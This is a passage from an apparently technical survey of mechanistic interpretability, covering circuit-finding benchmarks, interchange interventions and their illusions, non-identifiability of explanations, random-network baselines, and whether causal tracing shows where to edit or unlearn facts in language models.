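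The circuit track doesn't judge a method by a single circuit. It takes circuits of many sizes, some with as little as 0.1 per cent of the network's connections, and measures the faithfulness of each as

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(network) − m(nothing)),

where m is how strongly the output favours the right answer over the answer to the other prompt. "Nothing" means the network with every component patched. The circuit-model distance is the average gap between f and 1 across sizes, so 0 is best. The circuit performance ratio is the average of f itself, and higher is better. A ratio above 1 means that the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the whole network does, which can happen if they leave out components like the Negative Name Movers. An engineer who wants to understand a behaviour needs a low distance, while one who wants to strengthen it may prefer a high ratio.

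Of the methods Mueller and colleagues tried, attribution methods and methods that learn which components to keep were best at finding circuits. Three teams submitted eight new circuit methods to a shared task later in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports these scores, with the distance before the ratio.

| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, questions about colours |
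|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03, 1.20 | 0.15, 0.26 | 0.07, 0.85 |
| The same, with gradients averaged over steps between the two prompts | 0.03, 1.85 | 0.02, 1.63 | 0.08, 1.16 |
| New entry: average of four methods | 0.03, 2.43 | 0.02, 1.88 | 0.04, 1.19 |
| New entry: stable connections only | 0.02, 1.89 | 0.01, 1.71 | 0.08, 1.04 |

Random circuits had distances of about 0.7, so all of these methods did better than chance. Averaging the gradients helped greatly for Qwen-2.5 on the indirect-object task. This fits the finding that attribution patching depends on which run supplies the gradient. The new entries improved the ratio more than the distance, which was already close to zero. In GPT-2 small, the average of four methods also beat patching each connection separately, which had a ratio of 2.30. This is possible because testing connections one at a time misses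 their interactions.

The entry in the last row discards connections whose estimated effect changes sign from one sample of data to another. Arad and colleagues think this may make a circuit behave more like the whole model. But it didn't work well for Llama-3.1's answers to the questions about colours, where its distance was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for the method in the second row. Another entry, which scores whole paths from input to output, did well on GPT-2 small but had a distance of 0.57 on Qwen-2.5's indirect objects, not far from random.

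On the variable track, entrants propose which features of the activations hold a variable, and the organisers swap those features to see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Distributed alignment search did best in Mueller and colleagues' comparison, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. The comparison somewhat favours distributed alignment search because it is trained on the outputs the algorithm predicts, and sparse autoencoders are not. But it is fair for an engineer who already has an algorithm in mind, since she can use those outputs too. One team in the shared task later made significant gains with non-linear transformations of the activations, though a more flexible transformation also makes it easier to fit a wrong algorithm.

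### Where a hypothesis holds

An average accuracy doesn't show which inputs caused the failures. In the table of sums, the accuracy is 60 per cent, but the hypothesis works whenever both inputs have the same second number. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for such patterns automatically. They take inputs that the network handles correctly, try swaps in both directions between every pair, and link the pair if both swaps succeed. They then search for a large group in which at least 98 per cent of the possible links exist, and train a classifier to recognise new inputs that belong to it. From the four inputs in the table, the method would group [1, 3, 5], [2, 3, 1] and [6, 3, 4] and leave out [4, 5, 6].

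In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate the formula

(p and q) or r,

where p, q and r are comparisons between pairs of tokens. The network was right 99.7 per cent of the time. Distributed alignment search found a direction in layer 7 that seemed to hold the final answer, with an accuracy of about 78 per cent. Li and colleagues found that the inputs in the successful group nearly all had "p and q" false. For those inputs the answer is simply r, so the direction held r and not the answer. They added "p and q" to the algorithm as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which separated p from q.

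They concluded from this that the network evaluates the formula as written, not as the logically equivalent "(p or r) and (q or r)". An engineer who relied on the 78 per cent figure might have edited the direction to reverse the network's answers, but the edit would have failed whenever "p and q" was true.

Another experiment tested Gemma-2-2B on prompts with ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as who filled the cup. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by storing the position of the relevant statement. Only 24 per cent of prompt pairs passed swaps in both directions. The successful group consisted mainly of prompts where the relevant statement was among the first three or the last. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already noticed that the hypothesis fails in the middle of the list, so the experiment served mainly to check the method.

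Li and colleagues used classifiers to select prompts. Swaps succeeded 90 per cent of the time among prompts selected by the position of the statement, and 98 per cent among those selected by sparse autoencoder features. An engineer could run such a classifier before making an edit to find out whether the edit is likely to work on a given prompt.

The third experiment concerned the languages spoken in different cities. Researchers had designed a version of distributed alignment search to isolate one attribute of a city, such as its continent, from the others. When used to isolate language in Llama-3.1 8B, it was only 14.3 per cent accurate on new pairs. English-speaking cities formed one group within which it succeeded and Spanish-speaking cities formed another, with an accuracy of around 98 per cent in each. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the directions separate a few major languages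 but don't represent language in general. Even this may claim too much, because swapping the language of two English-speaking cities shouldn't change anything, so directions with no effect would also succeed within that group.

Someone must propose an algorithm and an alignment before the method can be used. Li and colleagues mostly tested algorithms with a single intermediate variable, and they expect large successful groups to be harder to find when several variables interact.

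### Swaps that work through a dormant path

High accuracy can also be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, argue that swapping the values along a set of directions can produce the predicted change in output by activating a normally dormant path. The directions then appear to hold a variable that the network stores elsewhere.

In an example network with three hidden neurons, the activations on an input x are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second activation plus the third. The output therefore always equals x. Its value comes entirely from the third neuron, because the first has no connection to the output and the second is always 0.

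Now compare the inputs 1 and 5, which produce (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Suppose a search for the variable that holds x settles on the direction (1, 1, 0), an equal mixture of the first two neurons. Copying the coordinate along this direction from the second run into the first adds (2, 2, 0), which gives

(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1).

The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if the direction held x. The same happens for every pair of inputs, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100 per cent. The swap works because the first neuron differs between the runs, and copying the mixture turns that difference into a change in the second neuron, which does affect the output.

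An engineer who trusted this result might halve the weight that feeds the first neuron, hoping to halve the output, but the output wouldn't change. Even if she removed the first two neurons, the output would still be x. Dropping the disconnected neuron from the direction can expose the problem. This leaves (0, 1, 0), and because the activation along that direction is 0 in both runs, swapping it has no effect. Makelov and his colleagues reported such illusions in the indirect-object task and in the recall of facts. They didn't reject swapping directions in general, and described a case in the indirect-object task where earlier work on the circuit supported the direction they had found.

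Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that this notion of an illusion is too broad, because it also condemns explanations that everyone would accept. The same small network bears them out. The third neuron really does carry x, but its direction is also the sum of a disconnected part and a dormant one:

(0, 0, 3) = (1, −1, 2) + (−1, 1, 1).

Moving the activations along (1, −1, 2) changes the output by 2 × (−1) + 2 = 0, so that part is disconnected. On any normal input, the coordinate along (−1, 1, 1) is proportional to −x + 0 + x = 0, so that part is dormant. The correct explanation would therefore also count as an illusion by this criterion. The reply also argued that the illusions found in real models resulted from how Makelov and his colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

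The reply is a sound objection to the definition, since splitting a direction into a disconnected part and a dormant part can't by itself show that an explanation is false. But the difference between the third neuron and the direction (1, 1, 0) still matters to an engineer, because removing the third neuron sets the output to 0, while removing the other two changes nothing. Swapping a direction can't reveal this, no matter how many pairs of inputs the researcher tries, so she also has to intervene on the neurons that make up the direction or on the weights that feed them.

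### Predicting the effect of an edit

Suppose the original hypothesis about the sum is correct, and L3 passes every swap. An engineer can then put L3 into the state it has when S1 is 9 and predict that the output will be 9 plus the third number, even if she hasn't tried that combination before. If the accuracy was instead 98 per cent, she should expect about 98 per cent of such edits to work, provided she draws them from the same kinds of inputs.

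The prediction doesn't cover every edit she might make. If she pushes L3 further than any input does, as strong steering may, its activation has no translation into a value of S1. The swaps also don't change the weights, so they don't show what will happen if she retrains the network or edits the weights that compute S1. And the algorithm describes only one task, but the component may be used in others, so some tests, like the one with cities, check that changing one attribute doesn't change the rest.

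For developers who can still train the network, the Stanford AI Lab describes interchange intervention training, which uses swaps as well as ordinary inputs. For the sum, the network would learn to output 9 for [1, 3, 5], and to output 14 for the same input when L3's value comes from the run on [4, 5, 6]. The developer chooses where S1 will be instead of looking for it afterwards. In preliminary work, adding a similar objective improved small language models trained to imitate larger ones.

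## Does the evidence single out one explanation?

More than one algorithm may pass every swap a researcher tries. Realists about interpretability hold that a network runs one particular algorithm, which research should uncover. Pluralists hold that several explanations may be acceptable, because people explain a network for different purposes and simplify it in different ways. Pluralists can easily accept one account of a language model in terms of attention heads and another in terms of grammar. It is harder to accept two accounts that cover the same behaviour in the same detail but disagree about which neurons produce it.

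Realists and pluralists both need to know whether the evidence can distinguish between rival explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a realist who wants to recover the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. A pluralist who recommends an explanation to an engineer needs to know whether a rival explanation would have led the engineer to edit the model differently.

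### Two sources of ties

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data they could in principle collect would leave only one possible value for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends this to explanations using the expected error L(e) from the first section. An explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest expected error, apart from differences that people have agreed to ignore, such as swapping the labels 0 and 1. Collecting more inputs gives a better estimate of L(e), but only a new kind of question or a shorter list of candidates can break a tie between candidates with equal expected errors. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and that nobody can tell apart without a magnet.

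Some ties arise because the evidence puts too few constraints on the explanation. Many different probes may read a concept equally well from the same activations. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. If φ is the encoder, ψ the decoder and a the activations, then for any reversible mixing m,

ψ(m(m⁻¹(φ(a)))) = ψ(φ(a)).

The features m⁻¹(φ(a)) can therefore mix speech with music and still reconstruct the activations exactly as well as features that separate the two. The sparsity penalty rules out many of these mixtures, but not necessarily all.

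Other ties arise from redundancy, where the network really does contain several causes that would each have been enough. In the max network, either M or B is enough to produce a 1. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this network to compare four possible circuits. Each circuit sets the components outside it to 0, so a circuit without M ignores any intervention on M. If the input x equals 1 with probability p, the circuits have these error rates:

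| Circuit | Normal running | M forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M alone | 0 | 0 | 1 − p |
| B alone | 0 | 1 − p | 0 |
| M and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | p | 1 | 1 |

M alone, B alone, and the two together are all perfect circuits when the network runs normally. Preferring the smallest circuit rejects the combined one, which is the only one that is right about both interventions, and leaves a tie between the other two. No other general preference could break that tie, because swapping M and B leaves the network unchanged. Forcing each component to 1 in turn rules out both single-component circuits and leaves only the combined one.

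### Counting explanations in small networks

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* looks for ties in networks small enough for a computer to check a very large share of the candidate explanations. It trains one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It then searches for explanations in two ways.

In one search, which began with circuits, the researchers tried every circuit in the network and kept those that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to read every neuron in each of these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched the neuron's activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 readings each, or 45,543 explanations in all.

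The other search began with two algorithms, each a formula for XOR. The researchers looked for groups of neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate results, and kept only alignments with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. They found 159 such alignments, including some for each formula.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the other search. No network had only one circuit with only one reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one alignment.

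These totals make the disagreement look worse than it is. In another XOR network, the researchers tested 56 formulas and found that four of them fitted, with twelve alignments between them. Two of the four were

not (A and B), and (A or B)

not ((A and B) or not (A or B)).

Both formulas assign "A and B" to the same neuron, and both allow "A or B" to be assigned to either of the same two neurons. They differ only in which value is labeled 1 and which 0, so they imply the same effect for every intervention.

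All twelve alignments assign "A and B" to the second neuron of the first layer, but some assign "A or B" to the first neuron and others to the third. An engineer who wanted to delete the neuron her explanation left unused might therefore delete the first or the third, depending on which alignment she found.

The circuit search also used a weak test, because it compared outputs only when the network ran normally. The alignments are more troubling, since they passed every swap. But these are toy networks that may have had far more capacity than they needed. When the researchers trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four.

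They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and searched its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. Nobody can run an exhaustive search on a language model, but the backup heads in GPT-2 small show that redundancy also occurs in language models.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

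All the alignments in the XOR experiments assigned a variable to whole neurons, and distributed alignment search assigns it to directions. The definition of causal abstraction requires neither. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) considers alignments that re-describe a layer's activations with any reversible function, however complicated. It proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a function can match any network perfectly to any algorithm. Two of the assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that the later layers can produce every possible output.

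A lookup table shows roughly why. Suppose the proposed algorithm for XOR computes "A or B" and "not both", and outputs 1 when both are true. If the four inputs produce four different patterns of activations, a table can list the right values of the two variables next to each pattern, whatever the network does with those patterns. Copying "A or B" from the run on (0, 0) into the run on (1, 1) sets both variables to 0, a combination that no input produces, and the algorithm then outputs 0. Whoever builds the table can make the network pass this test by choosing an entry that translates the new combination into any pattern from which the later layers also output 0.

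Sutter and colleagues tested this on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. On a task like the earlier comparison of two pairs of shapes, non-linear alignments reached more than 80 per cent accuracy. On the indirect-object task, the alignments reached 100 per cent in randomly initialised language models. They were also near-perfect in the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task.

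Flexible alignments can also hide real differences. The original work on distributed alignment search found that the proposed algorithm was easier to match to a network's first layer than to later ones. This pattern disappeared when Sutter and colleagues used more powerful alignments.

Restricting alignments to linear functions avoids the problem, but there is evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear search would miss. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they see no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated alignment. Considering an alignment's complexity as well as its accuracy partly helps, because they found that simpler alignments were enough for perfect accuracy on the indirect-object task as training progressed. A claim that a simple alignment works on the trained network, when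 only a very complicated one works on a random network, is much stronger than a claim of 100 per cent accuracy.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. In the standard analysis, some regions of its brain seemed to respond. The researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

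Like the dead salmon, a network with random weights can produce results that look meaningful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an experiment in which a BERT model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Many quantities computed from its activations seemed to correlate with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations but wouldn't explain the probe's success. Random layers still give different words different activations, so a probe can learn to tell "wonderful" from "terrible".

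The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. If B copies are tested, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random copies match the real network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to reach the usual 5 per cent threshold if none of them matches the real network.

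The sentiment experiment compared a trained BERT with 100 random copies on 1,000 review sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment far better than chance. None did significantly better than probes on the random copies, although the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. In a third experiment, probes on a small Pythia model predicted the latitude and longitude of places. The word embeddings, which are the numbers the model starts from, already accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation. With random layers, this fell to about 38 per cent by the end. The trained layers kept more of the information and were clearly ahead by the final layers.

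The sentiment result shows that a probe's success is poor evidence that training put the information in BERT, since much of it is already in the words. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. A researcher who wants to attribute the information to the trained layers should report how much better the probe does on the trained network than on the random ones, instead of how much better it does than guessing.

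Testing a method on random networks can show that it finds explanations in any network, but it doesn't help choose between two explanations of a trained one. If training had produced both M and B, circuits containing only M or only B would each easily outperform their random counterparts. In 2024, Shi and colleagues developed hypothesis tests for whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it and whether it is minimal. Such tests can reject a bad circuit, but several circuits may pass.

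### Narrowing the candidates

When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, the right remedy depends on the cause. If the candidates are too loosely constrained, researchers can restrict them, for instance by allowing only linear alignments or small circuits. They should present this restriction as an assumption, because the evidence from the network doesn't confirm it. The assumption is reasonable if there are independent grounds for it, but *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* questions whether researchers should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it needs one more neuron. In its experiments, preferring simpler explanations still left more than one candidate.

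Better data can sometimes replace such preferences. Joshi and colleagues discuss sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in some unknown set of concepts. If the concepts vary enough across the pairs, the method provably recovers them, up to their order and scale. But if sentiment never changes without topic, the method can't separate the two. The guarantee covers only what the features represent, so researchers still have to intervene to find out whether the network uses them.

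When the network is redundant, researchers need more interventions. A new intervention can rule out an explanation that has been perfect so far but can't restore one that has failed, so using fewer interventions can't produce a unique explanation. The difficulty is knowing which interventions to add. The choice was obvious in the max network, and the edits in the digit experiment described earlier came from a list of known hypotheses. In a large model, one route may replace another only on certain inputs, and researchers won't necessarily know which inputs those are.

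*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests that an explanation should also account for what it leaves out. Anyone who proposed M alone would then have to show that B has no effect, but forcing B to 1 would show that it has one.

If several explanations remain, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them as the result. For the max network in normal running, the result would be that either route is enough. A list of 45,543 explanations would not help anyone, but describing what they have in common might. In the XOR network with twelve alignments, an engineer could rely on the second neuron's role, because it is the same in every alignment, and run further tests on the other two neurons.

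### An audit of published claims

Researchers often write as if only one explanation fits the evidence. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* lists well-known papers that describe discovering or recovering "the circuit" for a task. Joshi and colleagues tried to measure such language in the study mentioned earlier, a pilot covering 186 claims from 50 papers. They assigned each paper's method and each claim's wording to one of Pearl's three levels (association, intervention, counterfactual) and recorded how far the claim exceeded the method.

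| How far the wording exceeds the method | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 86 | 46.5% |
| One level | 76 | 41.1% |
| Two levels | 23 | 12.4% |

The table omits one purely conceptual claim. Of the other 185 claims, 53.5 per cent went beyond the method, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 44 to 63 per cent.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made these judgements under human oversight. Seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then classified the same claims from the same instructions. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and had decided in advance that 0.6 would count as substantial. The models reached 0.66 on the level of the method but 0.56 on the level of the claim, and all seven agreed about the claim's level in 34.4 per cent of cases. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked from the fixed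 instructions, it found an excess in 41.9 per cent of claims, down from 53.5 per cent in its original judgements. Even strong agreement between the models would be limited evidence, since they learned from much the same texts.

The result also depends on how verbs are interpreted. The instructions treated "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, so if a paper used a probe to show that a model "encodes" tense, its claim was rated two levels above what its method could support. But the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim that needs only associational evidence. By that standard, the same paper's claim would match its method. The instructions also coded "the circuit" as counterfactual, although whether a circuit is the only one is a separate question. A researcher could know exactly what would have happened on one input without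 a certain head and still not know whether another circuit would explain the behaviour equally well.

Joshi and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They calculate that the share falls to 47.0 per cent if they excuse claims that went beyond what the method supports only by using a conventional verb or the word "the".

### Which counterfactuals a rerun can settle

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. One of their examples uses the prompts from the earlier patching experiment. It concerns what the model would have answered on the Eiffel Tower prompt if its layer 5 activations had been those it produces on the Colosseum prompt.

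Pearl's method for answering counterfactual questions has three steps: inferring the background conditions from what actually happened, changing the variable of interest, and working out the result with the background held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching performs only the second step and lacks the structural model that the other two require.

But a network with known weights is a fully specified structural causal model. Its background consists only of the prompt and any random draws, and a researcher can record both. The researcher can therefore answer the question exactly by rerunning the Eiffel Tower prompt with the Colosseum activations in layer 5.

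The researcher has to specify the change fully. "What if this head had been inactive?" could mean setting the head's output to zero or to its average over many prompts. Each version of the question has a definite answer, but the two answers may differ.

Questions about concepts are harder to settle. The model discussed earlier represents a request's harmfulness as H and the hostility of its tone as T. If it refuses whenever H + T/2 is above 1.5, it will refuse a request with H = 4 and T = 4, because the total is 6. Would it still have refused if it had not represented the request as harmful?

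One researcher sets H to 0 and leaves T alone, so the total is 2 and the model still refuses. Another uses the steering vector from the earlier example, which she built from examples where harmful requests were also more hostile. Subtracting it lowers H by 4 and T by 2, so the total is 1 and the model answers. Both researchers would say they had removed the harmfulness. Anyone can repeat their runs and get the same outputs, but rerunning the network can't show which change corresponds to the question in English.

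Controlled supervision helps here. With pairs of requests that differ in harmfulness but not in tone, the second researcher could discover that her vector also changes T. The pairs would not settle whether a hostile tone is part of what people mean by "harmful", which someone has to decide before the question has an answer. Joshi and colleagues are therefore right about many counterfactuals that use human concepts, but their view is too sweeping for those that specify the activations.

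### When a tie matters

Two explanations that predict the same result for every intervention someone plans to make are equally useful for those interventions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* gives a precedent from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, so a physicist can use either.

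In the max network, an engineer who only wants to force M to 1 can use either the circuit with M alone or the circuit with both components. If she later deletes M, only the circuit with both components will predict the result correctly.

A tie between explanations can matter for justifying a decision even if nobody plans to change the model. When the lender described earlier refuses a woman on a low income, an explanation citing only her income predicts the refusal perfectly, and so does one citing only her sex. If the lender reported only her income, it would leave out the reason she has most cause to contest.

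An engineer can check for harmful ties by listing the edits she is considering and working out what each surviving explanation predicts for them. If the predictions for an edit differ, she should test it before relying on any explanation. If they agree, she can use the simplest explanation without settling which is true, although they may all be wrong, since the correct one may not have been among the candidates.

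## Does finding where a behaviour arises show where to change it?

If restoring a component's activation brings a behaviour back, that does not by itself show that the component is the right place to change the behaviour. Patching replaces an activation during a single run, while a lasting edit changes the weights and has to work on other prompts without damaging the rest of the model. Researchers have tested whether locating a behaviour shows where to edit it, most thoroughly for facts that language models recall, such as the city where a landmark stands.

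### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made the best-known case for inferring where to change a behaviour from where it arises, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They located facts with causal tracing, a form of denoising in which both runs use the same prompt. In one example, the model should complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They corrupted the second run by adding random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", then restored one activation at a time and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

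The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Restoring the residual stream only in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this recovery came from the neuron blocks, whose contributions recovered up to 6.6 points there, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues inferred that neuron blocks in the middle layers look up facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of its name, and that attention heads later carry the result to the end of the prompt.

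They tested this by editing a single block with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats the block's second weight matrix, W, as a memory. The neuron activations that a subject produces are a key, k, and the block adds the corresponding value, Wk, to the residual stream. Editing the model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris takes three steps.

1. Find the key k\* by running the model on 50 short random texts, each followed by the landmark's name, and averaging the neuron activations at the last token.
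2. Find a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the block outputs it, but hardly changes how the model continues "The Space Needle is a".
3. Replace W with

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*),

where C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text.

Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by v\* − Wk\* multiplied by

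k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*.

Suppose C is the identity matrix and k\* = (1, 0). A subject with the key (0, 1) keeps its old value, but one with the key (0.5, 0.8) receives half of the change. The edit is therefore specific only if subjects have sufficiently different keys.

Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time, with these results in per cent:

| Method | New answer beats the true one | The same, on paraphrases | True answer still wins for similar subjects |
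|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer, small changes only | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning either spread the false fact to similar subjects or failed to carry it over to paraphrases, while ROME largely avoided both problems. Across the layers and tokens the researchers tried, ROME worked best on average in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, roughly where tracing had located the facts. But they also conjectured that any of the middle blocks could store any fact. If so, despite this apparently strong confirmation, tracing a fact to one block is little reason to edit that block rather than its neighbours.

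### Tracing and editing one fact at a time

Averages over many facts can't show whether tracing a particular fact helps someone edit it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model, completed correctly. They then used ROME to rewrite each fact at nine layers, one layer at a time. For every fact and layer, they compared the tracing effect with the rewrite score, which is how much the edit raised the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

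Edits did not generally work better where the tracing effect was stronger, as they should have if tracing showed where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent. Many facts traced most strongly to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet ROME could rewrite them at layer 6.

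ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 per cent at every layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. The choice of layer probably explained so much because edits at the last layer worked badly. Hase and colleagues still reached the same conclusion with three other editing methods, and when they scored the edits on paraphrases and similar subjects.

They also tried tasks that were more like tracing, such as erasing a fact or reinforcing it. The closest match was making the model give the right answer to the noisy prompt, which has little practical use. Tracing was noticeably related to success only on that task, and even there it explained only about 3 per cent more of the variation. This result partly fits the distinction between denoising and noising, since tracing measures what a component does in a damaged run and an edit normally has to work in an intact one.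 That distinction can't be the whole explanation, because locating facts by setting activations to zero did not help either.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing involve different questions. Tracing shows which activations carry a fact as the model processes a prompt, while editing requires knowing where a change would best alter the model's output. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, an edit to one layer may override what the others have added. Hase and colleagues still see some value in tracing, since it had helped to identify the last token of the subject's name as a good place to edit.

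### A store, a spare and a relay

Suppose Ann and Ben both play basketball, and an engineer wants a network to output golf as Ann's sport. In this network, a block of neurons, S, contains a table that matches names to sports. A later block, T, could hold a similar table but is empty. Both blocks add their output to the residual stream. A component, R, reads the sport from the stream and completes sentences such as "Ann plays the sport of". Another component reads the stream to answer multiple-choice questions.

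To trace the sentence completion, the engineer adds noise to Ann's name, so that S can't find the right entry, and then restores one output at a time. Restoring either S or R brings back "basketball", but restoring T has no effect. She then tries editing each one. In S, she changes Ann's entry to golf. In T, she adds an entry for Ann that cancels "basketball" and adds "golf". R never receives the name, so the best she can do is make it write "golf" whenever it reads "basketball".

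| Edited component | Tracing effect | Ann, completion | Ann, multiple choice | Ben, completion | Ann's old entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | golf | golf | basketball | gone |
| T | 0 | golf | golf | basketball | still in S |
| R | 1 | golf | basketball | golf | still in S |

S and R have the same tracing effect, but R is a bad place to edit. It only passes the sport on, so changing it affects Ben and does not change Ann's multiple-choice answer. T has no tracing effect, yet editing it changes the answers exactly as editing S does. Hase and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in real models. The difference between S and T matters when the fact has to be erased, for example because Ann has asked for her data to be deleted. After the edit to T, anyone can still recover "basketball" by reading the stream before it reaches T or by undoing the edit.

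### Newer results on editing facts

Later studies suggest that how useful tracing is depends on the model and the editing method. In *Behemoth* (2026), which used models trained on synthetic data, the first neuron block had the largest effect at the subject's name and was also the best block to edit with ROME. But fine-tuning preserved the model's accuracy best when applied to the last blocks, which tracing had not identified. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing results with editing success across the layers of LLaDA and Dream, which generate text by filling in masked words. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing indicated. Two other localisation methods agreed closely with tracing in both models, so inaccurate measurement of the causal effects is unlikely to explain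 the poor match in Dream.

Tracing can also give several locations for one fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing located the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. An engineer who wants to edit one layer would have to choose among these three.

Editing a layer may also do too much damage, even if tracing finds a strong effect there. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) found that the effect at the last token of the subject often peaked in early layers, but editing those layers considerably weakened the model's general abilities. For Llama-3.1 and Llama-3.2, it therefore edited middle layers, where the effect at the last token of the prompt was strongest. Tracing still helped suggest candidate layers, but they needed testing for side effects.

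Choosing layers by tracing can work only slightly better than a simple rule. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared layers chosen by tracing with the last three layers of Gemma 3. The results differed by less than half a point on edit success, generalisation and effect on unrelated inputs. On finer-grained tests, tracing improved generalisation from 70.9 to 75.0, but the score for leaving other things unchanged fell from 19.8 to 17.4. Some new methods, such as *Moir* (2026), still use tracing to choose a run of adjacent layers, which is a reasonable starting point if the choice only has to suit most facts.

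A successful edit is also weak evidence that a behaviour arises at the edited location. To make a model more truthful, *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) searched for the best edit to each of 24 randomly chosen attention heads. For five of these heads, editing that head alone worked as well as editing a larger group, although probes could not read truthfulness well from any of the five. These heads may be like T, which can control the answer without having produced it.

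### Erasing what a model knows

Unlearning means removing particular information or abilities from a trained model. This is harder than changing an answer, because the information must not come back when someone rephrases the question or retrains the model a little. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that causal tracing often picks components like R, which extract a fact and format it as an answer. They instead edited the earlier neuron blocks that look the fact up.

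For athletes and their sports, they trained a probe on each layer and located the lookup in the layers where the probe's accuracy rose sharply. For a more varied set of facts, they used path patching to find first the components that affect the answer directly, and then the neuron blocks that act through those components. They compared fine-tuning these blocks with fine-tuning the same number of weights chosen by tracing or at random, and with fine-tuning the whole model.

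In one task, they trained three models with seven to nine billion weights to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. The training used sentence completions, and the test used multiple-choice questions. Only the edits to the lookup blocks carried over meaningfully to the test, where models edited there chose the new answer over 40 per cent more often than models edited elsewhere. The researchers then retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63 per cent of the forgotten information returned in the models edited by tracing, compared with about 20 per cent in those edited at the lookup blocks. Probes could also still recover the original sports almost perfectly from early layers of the models edited by tracing.

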